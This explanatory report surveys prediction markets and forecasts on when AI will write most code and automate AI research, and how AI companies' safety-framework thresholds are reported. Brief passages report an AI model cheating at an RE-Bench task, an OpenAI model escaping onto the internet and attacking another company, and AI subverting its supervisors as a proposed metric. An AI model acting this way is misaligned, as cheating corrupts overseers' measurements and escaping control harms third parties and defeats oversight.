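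Google's series of figures is the longest. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts AI's share of the company's new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, all subject to developers' review. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites the 75% figure alongside a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. Futurum Group contrasts companies' claims with a study in the journal *Science* that analyzed over 30 million Python contributions to GitHub.

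| Source of the figure | Date | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code at Google |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude |
| JetBrains survey | 2026 | 47% | New code |
| Sonar survey | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated "or significantly assisted" |
| *Science* study | published January 2026 | 29% | Python functions by US programmers on GitHub |

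The *Science* figure is the only one here that doesn't depend on a company or a developer describing their own work. It is also the oldest, since the researchers must have collected their data well before publication, and it covers only one programming language. The Sonar figure also uses a broad definition of AI's share, counting in full any code that a person wrote with significant help from AI.

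None of these shares measures how much AI does alone. AI could write most of the lines at a company while a person still has to steer or contribute to 90 of every 100 code changes. A market on whether AI writes most of the company's code would then resolve to yes, even though one on whether AI makes most of its code changes unaided would resolve to no.

### Half of all software projects

One Manifold market comes closer to covering whole pieces of work. Traders bet on whether, by 2030, AI will primarily create over 50% of software development projects "with minimal human coding". The probability was 70% in February 2026 and also 70% on AI Digest's list, last updated on June 26. The list gives a deadline of January 2030, so "by 2030" apparently means before that year begins. Neither listing gives the number of traders or any criteria beyond the title.

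The title leaves open what counts as a project, which is the most important choice. If every app that someone makes in an afternoon counts as much as a bank's payment system, AI may already create most projects, because people who could never program before can now produce several in a week. On that reading, 70% is far too low. If only projects at established companies count, the answer depends on how much correction and rewriting still qualifies as "minimal".

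Nobody keeps a census of software projects that could settle the question. The creator will probably have to rely on a survey or company reports, which count AI-written code in the different ways that produced figures as far apart as 29% and 80%. Some of the missing 30% may reflect doubt about how the creator will judge the result. A trader could be almost certain that AI will write most of the world's code by 2030 and still have good reason not to bet the price up to 95%.

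## Doing an AI researcher's work: Manifold markets and the AI 2027 questions, 2024 to 2026

Besides writing code, AI researchers decide what to study, design experiments and work out what the results mean. Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* covers the whole job, with forecasts for a series of dates. It requires an AI that does AI research better than the average human AI researcher working without AI. The AI must be able to do everything a current researcher does, including coming up with ideas, brainstorming with coworkers, writing, debugging and reviewing code, communicating results and writing papers.

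The question compares the AI with someone who isn't using AI, so the standard doesn't rise as researchers get better tools. The AI also qualifies if it can do all this in only one field of AI research, such as developing language models or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Yet the creator called the question "basically equivalent" to asking when we will have text AGI or transformative AI. That is hard to reconcile with the one-field clause, because an AI could replace interpretability researchers and still be a poor lawyer. A trader who relies on the clause should therefore pay more for YES than one who relies on the comparison with AGI.

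One trader thought it pointless to require brainstorming. If someone asked an AI for a better algorithm and it returned a program and a paper that beat the state of the art, the trader would call the AI better than humans at AI research, even though it wouldn't meet the detailed criteria. The creator named no test or judge, and another trader sold out of the market because the criteria were so subjective.

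### Reading the ladder

The table compares the prices on two archived copies of the page. The last column gives the chance, based on the March prices, that the event happens between one date and the next if it hasn't happened by the first date.

| Before | November 2025 | March 2026 | Chance since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 72% | 60% | – |
| 2035 | 76% | 69% | 23% |
| 2040 | 84% | 84% | 48% |
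| 2050 | 85% | 85% | 6% |
| 2070 | 88% | 88% | 20% |
| 2100 | 91% | 91% | 25% |

Since the first price is above 50%, the median date is before 2030. A more exact estimate requires assuming that the chance is the same in every month until the deadline. If the ladder gives probability P to a deadline T years away, the median is then T × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − P) years away. For March 2026 that is 3.8 × 0.693 / 0.916, or 2.9 years, which puts the median in early 2029. The November prices put it in February 2028.

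On the same assumption, four months without the event would have lowered the 72% only to about 69%. None of the traders explained the rest of the fall to 60% in their comments. The ladder had 42 traders in November and 44 in March, and they traded only about M250 in between, so one or two people may have moved the price.

The last column probably doesn't reflect anyone's actual beliefs. It would mean AI is twice as likely to overtake researchers in the late 2030s as in the early 2030s, and then has almost no chance of doing so in the 2040s. More likely, traders lowered the prices for the two nearest dates and left the others unchanged.

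Traders had little reason to do more. If a trader thinks the price for "before 2030" is ten points too high, a NO share costs M0.40 and is worth M0.50 to that trader, a return of about 6% a year. If the price for "before 2100" is also ten points too high, a NO share costs M0.09 and is worth M0.19, but the trader can't collect until 2100, so the return is about 1% a year. Someone who buys YES gets paid as soon as the event happens, perhaps within a few years. This difference tends to keep distant prices too high, so the 91% price for "before 2100" is poor evidence of how likely the event is by then.

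In March 2025, Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* stood at 28% before 2027 but only 26% before 2028. These prices were inconsistent, since anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2028. A trader could have bought NO on 2027 and YES on 2028 for M0.98 in total. At least one of the shares was certain to pay M1, and both would pay if the event happened during 2027. But the guaranteed profit may have been too small to attract anyone. It was only M0.02, it might have taken almost two years to arrive, and buying more than a few shares would have moved the prices. By May 2026, the prices were consistent, at 84% before 2027 and 89% before 2028.

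That market resolves YES if an AI scores above 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and development tasks that a computer can grade. Its title is about outperforming the best human expert, but an AI can reach that score without proposing a research idea or explaining one to a colleague. This is probably why its 2027 price was so much higher than the 2030 price on the AI-research ladder.

### Remote workers, self-improvement and a $1,000 bet

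A trader on the AI-research ladder compared it to *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, a Manifold market by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The quoted phrase comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 work by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and means roughly an AI that a company could hire like a remote employee. An AI that a company uses only internally counts if the public knows about it by December 24, 2027.

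Mowshowitz will follow Aschenbrenner's verdict if there is one and otherwise use his own judgment. One trader pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction. Another wondered whether the market was about a general remote worker or a software engineer, which would be much easier. The price was 54% in September 2024, with 167 traders, then 63% in November and 61% in December, when 187 people had traded M76,000. That is about twenty times the amount traded on the AI-research ladder, so loose criteria don't necessarily deter traders.

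The market on self-improvement has far more detailed criteria and almost no traders. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires one AI system to find a change to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the software that runs the trained model), make the change and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark. It must do this three times in a row without human intervention. People can't give it a list of possible improvements, and someone independent must verify the result. Unlike Question 406, which requires an AI to build a specified system, this market also requires the AI to work out which changes would be improvements.

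The 5% could mean two things. If it means 5% of the previous score, a model could qualify by rising from 20% to 21%, then to 22.05% and 23.2%. If it means percentage points, a model starting at 20% would have to reach 35%. Small tests can also show gains that are due to chance. A model that gets half the questions right has about a one in four chance of scoring at least five points higher on a new set of 100 questions without having improved. Three such gains in a row are much less likely, but a lab that tried many times could eventually get them by luck.

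In March 2026 this ladder stood at 36% before April 2028 and 50% before both December 2029 and December 2030. Any date between the last two fits as the median, and Manifold displayed April 10, 2030. Future Shock, the group whose methodology the market uses, predicted July 2027, give or take six months, which is about two years and nine months earlier than Manifold's date. But only two people had traded in the market, for a total of M189, so the disagreement is hard to take seriously.

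Another Manifold market, *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, is about how researchers actually work. It accompanies a $1,000 bet between its creator, who expects a no, and Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. Three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. A paper counts if an AI agent carried out the whole project from a single research goal and the human's entire contribution could be written as fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves yes if at least ten papers count. In March 2026 the price was 11% with 25 traders, and two of the three judges had yet to be named.

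The judges will have to rely on the researchers to reveal how many instructions they gave. With only 20 papers, chance could also affect the result. If AI did 40% of leading research this way and the 20 papers were a random sample, the chance of finding at least ten would be about 24%. At 30%, it would be about 5%. Researchers will also have done much of the work for a December paper months earlier, with older models, so the question could resolve no even if agents could do most of the research by the time the judges vote.

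### AI 2027 and the superhuman coder

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In the scenario, the leading AI developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, and each generation helps to build a better one, which leads to an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. AI takes over most cognitive work during 2027 and 2028, while signs accumulate that its goals differ from what its developers intended.

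The AI 2027 scenario depends on a milestone that *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls the superhuman coder. To reach it, the leading company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 engineers who each matched its best. The agents do not have to choose which experiments to run.

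The scenario puts this milestone in 2027, but the forecasters' medians in April 2025 were later. Lifland's was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. In their models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but a long tail of later dates pushed the medians later. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

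They also found a mistake in the code. One model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI progress on the way to the superhuman coder. If the speed rose from 1.1 to 8.5 times normal, the forecasters meant it to be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times normal at the halfway point, but their program calculated √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. In December 2025 they reported that the mistake had moved the model's median by about nine months.

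### The Metaculus series

*Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus question series about the AI 2027 scenario on June 12, 2025. The scenario's team advised on the questions, which cover AI capabilities, the race between countries, and government oversight.

The question closest to coding and research speed is Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), which opened the day before the announcement and probably belongs to the series. The score is on RE-Bench, with any time budget between 8 and 32 hours. The September and October 2025 estimates below come from the lists of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) and Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025). The June 2026 estimate was listed beside a question in the series, Metaculus' *Will a paper with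 an AI as an author be published*.

| Date of copy | Median for a score of 1.5 | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | March 31, 2027 | September 2026 to October 2027 | 13 |
| September 2025 | December 8, 2027 | April 2027 to February 2029 | 40 |
| October 2025 | July 30, 2027 | October 2026 to September 2028 | 50 |
| June 2026 | October 16, 2027 | not listed | 64 |

The median jumped by eight months when the number of forecasters tripled, then moved back by four. With groups this small, new forecasters probably explain much of the movement. Between August 2025 and June 2026, about ten months, the median moved later by six and a half months, so the expected wait became slightly shorter.

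Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of human attempts. The median score for people who took the same tests was 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI score in early 2025 was roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic excluded two of the seven tasks from their calculations, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The Metaculus listings give no resolution criteria, so it isn't clear whether those two tasks count.

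To become a superhuman coder, an AI that passed RE-Bench would still have to handle huge codebases, work from vague instructions without ready-made tests, run several connected projects, and become much faster and cheaper. Lifland's median estimates for these and the remaining gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Adding that to the Metaculus median of October 2027 gives the spring of 2031. The wait could be shorter, because AI would speed up the work as it improved, but a long delay at any one step could easily make it longer.

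The question of whether NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, will publish a paper with an AI as an author before 2028 stood at 63% in June 2026, with 118 forecasters. The conferences decide who may be listed as an author, so their rules matter as much as the AI's ability. The question could resolve no even if they accepted many papers that AI wrote almost alone, while a single paper listing an AI as an author for a modest contribution would be enough for a yes.

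The same Metaculus page listed a question titled "drop in AI workers by 2027" at 41% with 20 forecasters. That is 20 points below the last archived price on Mowshowitz's market, but the listing doesn't show whether "by 2027" includes 2027 itself. If it doesn't, the deadline was only six months away, which makes 41% a very bold forecast.

### Better than every living coder

Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) takes its deadline from a chart on the scenario's website, where the bar for AI coding passes the level of the best living person in January 2027. The market will resolve on February 1, 2027. Its original criteria for a yes required that AI be able to do every economically valuable coding task that a person could demonstrably do. One benchmark that AI hadn't mastered would be enough for a no if it contained a task a person could complete alone.

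In April 2025 a trader called Siebe commented that being superhuman at coding takes more than doing well on individual tasks, since someone also has to decide which tasks come first. Siebe expected the market to resolve yes without an intelligence explosion. The creator, HawkeyePierce, replied that the scenario compares AI agents with professional developers doing their jobs. For the market to resolve yes, an agent would have to be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing architecture, monitoring systems, setting priorities and fixing software that customers were already using. Siebe thought this was the right decision but not what the criteria had implied.

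HawkeyePierce exempted technical work specific to AI research because the scenario treats it separately. The scenario excludes choosing and prioritizing research ideas from the superhuman coder's job, but it requires the coder to be good at writing code for AI experiments. If the exemption also covers that code, the market could resolve yes with an AI that wouldn't be much use to OpenBrain.

The price was 32% in July 2025 with 35 traders and 40% on Manifold in August with 38. The 18% chance of AI surpassing human coders that AI Digest listed on June 26, 2026 is probably this market's price. The approaching deadline, rather than a loss of confidence, explains nearly all of the fall. The deadline was about 17.5 months away in August 2025 and about seven months away in late June 2026. If the monthly chance stayed constant, the 40% would fall to 1 − 0.6^(7.2/17.5), or 19%, by late June.

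Even 18% seems high. The clarification added a developer's whole job, but the description still includes the original sentence about any single task. Anyone arguing against a yes can cite either, and needs to find only one repeatable failure.

Traders also gave generous odds to a related prediction in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025). The scenario predicts that AI will be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches. When a trader asked why this wasn't already true, the creator redefined it as an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. The prediction traded at 45% in October 2025 and 48% the following March, with 61 traders on the whole set of predictions. But vluzko and AdamK had disagreed in January over whether AI was as good as a new graduate, and a consensus by the end of the year would require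 most people to agree with AdamK. The creator avoided predictions that nobody outside a company could check, such as whether OpenAI had a secret model helping with its own research.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to the technology news site The Information. Neither Manifold nor Metaculus seems to have run a question on these goals, although they are unusually definite.

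OpenAI therefore judged the first goal itself. In July 2026 its researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

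The evidence does show a large change in how the company works. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. This fits OpenAI's definition, since human interns need direction too, but would not fit one that required the intern to work alone.

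In October, FutureSearch (2026), apparently using an automated forecasting system, estimated a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a stricter milestone, which called for an "autonomous" system. The announcement had already happened, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about what "autonomous" meant.

Two years earlier, a Manifold user had written a more concrete definition for *AI for AI 1* (2024), a ladder on AI that can do "intern-level" machine learning engineering, or "a model that I can use instead of hiring an intern". The AI should be able to turn a paper into a rough working program, adjust a model's settings, plot its progress and compare two algorithms, without elementary mistakes such as testing a model on its training data. It doesn't have to invent algorithms or make code run faster. The coding agents of 2026 can very probably do everything the definition requires.

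But the ladder doesn't help in judging OpenAI's announcement. The creator resolved the January 2025 date to no, but in May 2026 the January 2026 date was still unresolved at 75%. The prices and the M8,618 total were the same as on Manifold in July 2025, so nobody had traded for ten months, even when the January 2026 deadline passed.

OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress toward its March 2028 goal, which it describes as an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* covers a separate target, the High level in OpenAI's safety framework. Another Manifold market, *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*, covers an observable step towards automated research. It resolves YES if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started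 and managed a training run costing over $1 million, without a person approving each step. The market stood at 31% in May 2026, but two traders had put only M21 into it.

If the monthly chance is constant, the AI-research ladder's March 2026 price of 60% before 2030 implies about 38% by March 2028, which is a rough guide to the odds of OpenAI meeting its target. That target may be easier than the ladder's, because OpenAI hasn't said that its automated researcher must beat the average human. But OpenAI has to meet it itself, while an AI from any company would count for the ladder.

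## Questions that wait for AI companies' own reports, from July 2025

Nobody seems to have run a market on OpenAI's research intern, but forecasters had been predicting a related announcement for over a year. In July 2025 Metaculus opened a series of questions (38787, 38789 and 38791) asking when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will first report that an AI has reached certain levels of ability at AI research. Each company had already defined these levels in its safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

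This makes the questions easy to settle, because Metaculus only has to read what the company published, not decide whether an AI is as good as an engineer. But it also means that the company that built the AI judges it and chooses when to publish.

### The thresholds as they stood in mid-2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Manifold market copied from the Metaculus question preserves the self-improvement definitions from version 2, dated April 15, 2025. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development.

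Either of two signs is enough for Critical. One is a "superhuman research scientist agent". A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI never explains how this differs from the narrow superhuman performance AI already shows. The other sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of twenty). This pace has to last for several months, so OpenAI could confirm the second sign only some months after the speed-up began.

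Google's thresholds come from its Frontier Safety Framework of February 4, 2025, as copied in Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*. A model reaches autonomy level 1 if it can fully automate the AI research pipeline at a cost competitive with that of people who use AI tools. It reaches uplift level 1 if it can substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, or if someone has already used it to do so.

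Doubling the rate of progress takes more than fast coding. If coding takes up a share f of the time behind each advance and AI makes it k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/k). If f is 40% and k is 10, research speeds up by a factor of 1.56. Google could therefore use AI to write nearly all its code and still fall well short of uplift level 1.

That summer, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined level 4 as an AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Level 5 was an AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure of progress that combines extra computing power with better algorithms.

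### Forecasts from autumn 2025

The table gives the latest archived forecast for each threshold, apart from Google's uplift level, which Manifold's market doesn't cover.

| Threshold | Median date | Platform and date of copy | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | December 16, 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 45 |
| OpenAI High | first half of 2028 | Manifold, December 2025 | 3 |
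| OpenAI Critical | September 2031 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 45 |
| Google autonomy level 1 | second half of 2027 | Manifold, October 2025 | 4 |
| Anthropic level 4 | August 14, 2027 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 2 |
| Anthropic level 5 | February 22, 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 2 |

Google's autonomy level 1 is close to OpenAI's Critical, since both describe AI that automates the whole of AI research. Yet Manifold's traders expected Google to report level 1 in late 2027, before they expected OpenAI to report a good assistant, and about four years before Metaculus's date for Critical. Nobody thought Google was far enough ahead to explain this. A more likely explanation is that "level 1" sounds like the lowest level on a scale. Only four people had traded, for a total of M570, so one person who skipped the definition could have produced the whole gap.

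The forecasts in Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) have the same weakness, since they are the personal opinions of only two people. These forecasters expect six months between the entry-level researcher and dramatic acceleration thresholds, while the OpenAI forecasters expect two years and nine months between High and Critical.

The OpenAI question had enough forecasters for changes in its medians to be informative. On October 1, 2025, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) showed medians of April 7, 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical, with 42 forecasters. By November 17, according to Metaculus, the High median was 16 weeks earlier and the Critical median 13 months earlier. A median date normally drifts later while nothing happens, so at least some forecasters had become more confident in earlier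 dates. Only three people had joined, so newcomers are a less likely cause than usual, but the formula gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few revisions could have caused the shift.

Manifold's version had the same prices and the same M870 of trading in December 2025 as in September. The ladder gave 46% to a report before January 2028 and 59% to one before July 2028, so its median was in the first half of 2028. In December, it still gave 16% to a report before 2026, which was only weeks away. A trader could have bought NO at M0.84 and very probably made 19% within a month, but nobody did.

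That stale 16% makes the prices for later deadlines misleading. The price for a report before 2027 was 31%, but if OpenAI reported nothing before 2026, the implied chance of a report during 2026 was (31 − 16)/(100 − 16), or about 18%, rather than almost one in three.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. In July 2026, OpenAI said that none of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, reached High in AI self-improvement. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

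The September card describes five tests. In one, the model looks for 41 real bugs that came up in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the others, it writes low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeds up the training of a small language model, improves an existing open model within five hours on one processor, and enters machine learning competitions. None of the tests requires the model to choose a research question.

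GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI placed this below its indicative threshold for High. One more bug would have raised the score to 80.5%, and the sampling error on a test this small is about six points. If the threshold was close to Astra's score, the model could have landed below it by chance.

Three days later, OpenAI announced its research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The two September statements are compatible, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But a reader of the press coverage could easily have thought that OpenAI was already past High. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) presented the agents' running time as three days' work for each human day. Taken literally, that would give each researcher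 three assistants, but an agent can run all day without producing what a mid-career engineer would produce in an hour.

OpenAI changed its assessment on November 17, 2026, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the decision that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets the High threshold" and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. EconoTimes reported the change the next day in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

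Based on the question's title, the answer for High should be November 17, 2026. The latest archived copy of the Metaculus page is from November 17, 2025, so it doesn't show whether that part was formally resolved. OpenAI has not reported Critical, so that part should still be open. The archived copies of the Google and Anthropic questions are also from autumn 2025 and show no resolution.

In November 2025, the Metaculus median implied a wait of three years and one month, but the report came after one year. If the chance were the same every month, that median would imply about a 20% chance of a report within a year, close to the 18% left on Manifold after removing the stale probability. Giving a one in five chance to something that then happens isn't a shocking miss, particularly since forecasters had to predict OpenAI's standards as well as its technology.

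### Ability, verdict and announcement

The phrase "first report" combines three separate events: a model becomes able to do the work, the company concludes that it can, and the company publishes that conclusion.

The gap between the first and the last could have been short in this case. The cards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came only 75 days apart. If OpenAI was right both times, one of its models crossed the threshold between the end of testing on GPT-6 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Reporting only at launches makes the reported date a little late, but it can't explain why the event came two years before the crowd's median.

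OpenAI also called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" that met High, so an earlier model may have met High without being released. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had been using the new models internally before releasing them. If OpenAI reveals next year that it judged in October that an internal model met High, the answer should remain November 17, because the question asks about the first report. Forecasters who wanted to know when the capability arrived would then have a date that is slightly too late.

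The three events were more visibly separate in cybersecurity. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also reported that the incident might not qualify, because the threshold could require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one giving control over the core of an operating system.

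OpenAI then announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. If Metaculus had asked when OpenAI would first report Critical in cybersecurity, someone would have had to decide whether "cannot rule out" counted as a report. Wildeford might have given a date in July for the capability itself. In self-improvement, OpenAI went from "does not reach" to "meets" without an intermediate statement, so the wording of the self-improvement question happened not to cause this problem.

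### Reasons to report late, and reasons not to

A company has a reason to delay declaring that a model has reached a threshold, because doing so brings obligations that can be expensive. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it encrypted the model's saved versions, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules. A rating of High in self-improvement also invites scrutiny from governments and from people who want AI development to slow down.

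Nobody outside the company can easily check a negative verdict either. The forum post on OpenAI's red line points out that in the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. Outsiders did evaluate biology and cybersecurity. For the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio tested biology and the security company Irregular tested cyber skills, but the self-improvement results again came only from OpenAI. The post argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses a threshold.

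That would help, but an evaluator with access only to the model couldn't tell whether it meets OpenAI's definition of High. The definition is based on the model's impact on OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, so the evaluator would need to observe those researchers or see the company's internal records. A lab that wanted to delay could keep asking for more evidence, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from honest caution.

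Companies also face pressure to announce that AI has started to accelerate AI research. Such an announcement impresses investors and recruits, and it supports people within the company who want more caution. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown. His case for a slowdown is presumably stronger if OpenAI admits how far its models have come.

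A company might also report that a model has reached a threshold before it is sure. In the September card, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to be very informative, and that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. If it had done the same for self-improvement, Metaculus would have had to decide whether treating a model as High counts as reporting that it "has achieved" High. Even among forecasters who agreed about the technology, those who expected a company to apply the label as a precaution should have given an earlier date than those who expected it to wait for proof.

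In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. OpenAI therefore has less to lose by reporting High if a rival has released such a system, because it could relax the requirements that follow.

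The November verdict is some evidence that a company will sometimes report an inconvenient result, but it doesn't show that the earlier negative verdicts were right. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the result, though he doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the cases where they mattered most.

### When a threshold changes under a question

These questions may stay open until 2041, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time. OpenAI had already rewritten its own before Metaculus asked these questions. The earlier version had a category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 as Low in that category, and a Low rating required only that a model take individual actions when told to. It rated o3-mini and its deep research tool as Medium, and a model could qualify for Medium by using ordinary software to do well-specified coding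 tasks on a small repository.

Suppose someone had opened a question in 2024 on when OpenAI would report High in Model Autonomy. OpenAI stopped assessing models in that category in April 2025. Metaculus could have annulled the question or treated High in AI self-improvement as the successor, but Medium in the old category and High in the new one differ so much that nobody could say whether the successor was easier or harder to reach.

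After another rewrite, whoever resolves the 2025 questions would face the same choice. If they follow the label, a company can move the answer by years by redefining "High". If they follow the 2025 definition, they have to judge for themselves, rather than rely on the company, whether a model meets a standard that the company no longer reports on. It is probably better to follow the 2025 definition, so that forecasters know what they are predicting, and to annul the question if the company's reports no longer address it.

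The issue seems not to have come up for OpenAI's High threshold. When OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

But OpenAI did change how it tests for the threshold. In December 2025 it assessed self-improvement in GPT-5.2 with four tests: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Nine months later, only MLE-Bench remained, and OpenAI had replaced many of its problems. The company had a good reason to drop OPQA, because it had found that some of the questions were impossible to solve under test conditions. Even so, a forecaster who in 2025 extrapolated scores on the old tests to predict the date of High would have relied on a cutoff that OpenAI no longer used.

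In 2025, Google ruled out both of its thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because the model did poorly on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks behind several of the Manifold and Metaculus questions. Google acknowledged that RE-Bench covers only some of the skills needed to automate research, so a low score can rule out full automation but a high score can't establish it. Once a model beats the experts on RE-Bench, Google can no longer use the test to argue that the thresholds haven't been reached, and its next report would have to rest on other evidence or on judgment. Forecasters predicting when Google will report that a threshold has been reached would then have to predict how it will handle that uncertainty.

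### Other numbers that a question could use

Question writers could ask about measurements instead of verdicts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a set of measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). They argue that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, provide little evidence about choosing research ideas, and don't show how much faster a real organization works. They also want to measure whether people can still supervise the research. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company with plenty of capable reviewers could still have a large gap if it never gave them time to review.

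The table lists the proposals that look most usable for forecasting, with an obvious difficulty for each.

| Metric | What a question could ask | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | How much goes on computing rather than people? | It also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Researcher headcount | How many human researchers remain? | A growing company may hire more people while automating most of their old work |
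| Researchers' time | How many hours go on coding, planning or checking AI's work? | Companies may sort the same activity differently |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive do researchers feel? | People may overestimate the help they get |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Which important choices does AI make or shape? | Someone must define "high-stakes" |
| AI subversion incidents | How often does AI undermine the people or systems supervising it? | Better detection raises the count |

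The capital share can mislead because it can rise even when AI has automated nothing. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget and keeps every researcher in the same job, the share rises to 89%. Questions based on employment statistics have a similar problem, since employment can also change for reasons other than automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For instance, they would worry if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers also found more defects in its work. A forecasting platform could ask about both and invite conditional forecasts.

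Outsiders could measure some of the metrics with little or no help from the companies. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by estimating headcount and the distribution of computing from public sources. Such estimates would be better resolution sources than a verdict of High, because two groups could produce them independently and a question could use the average.

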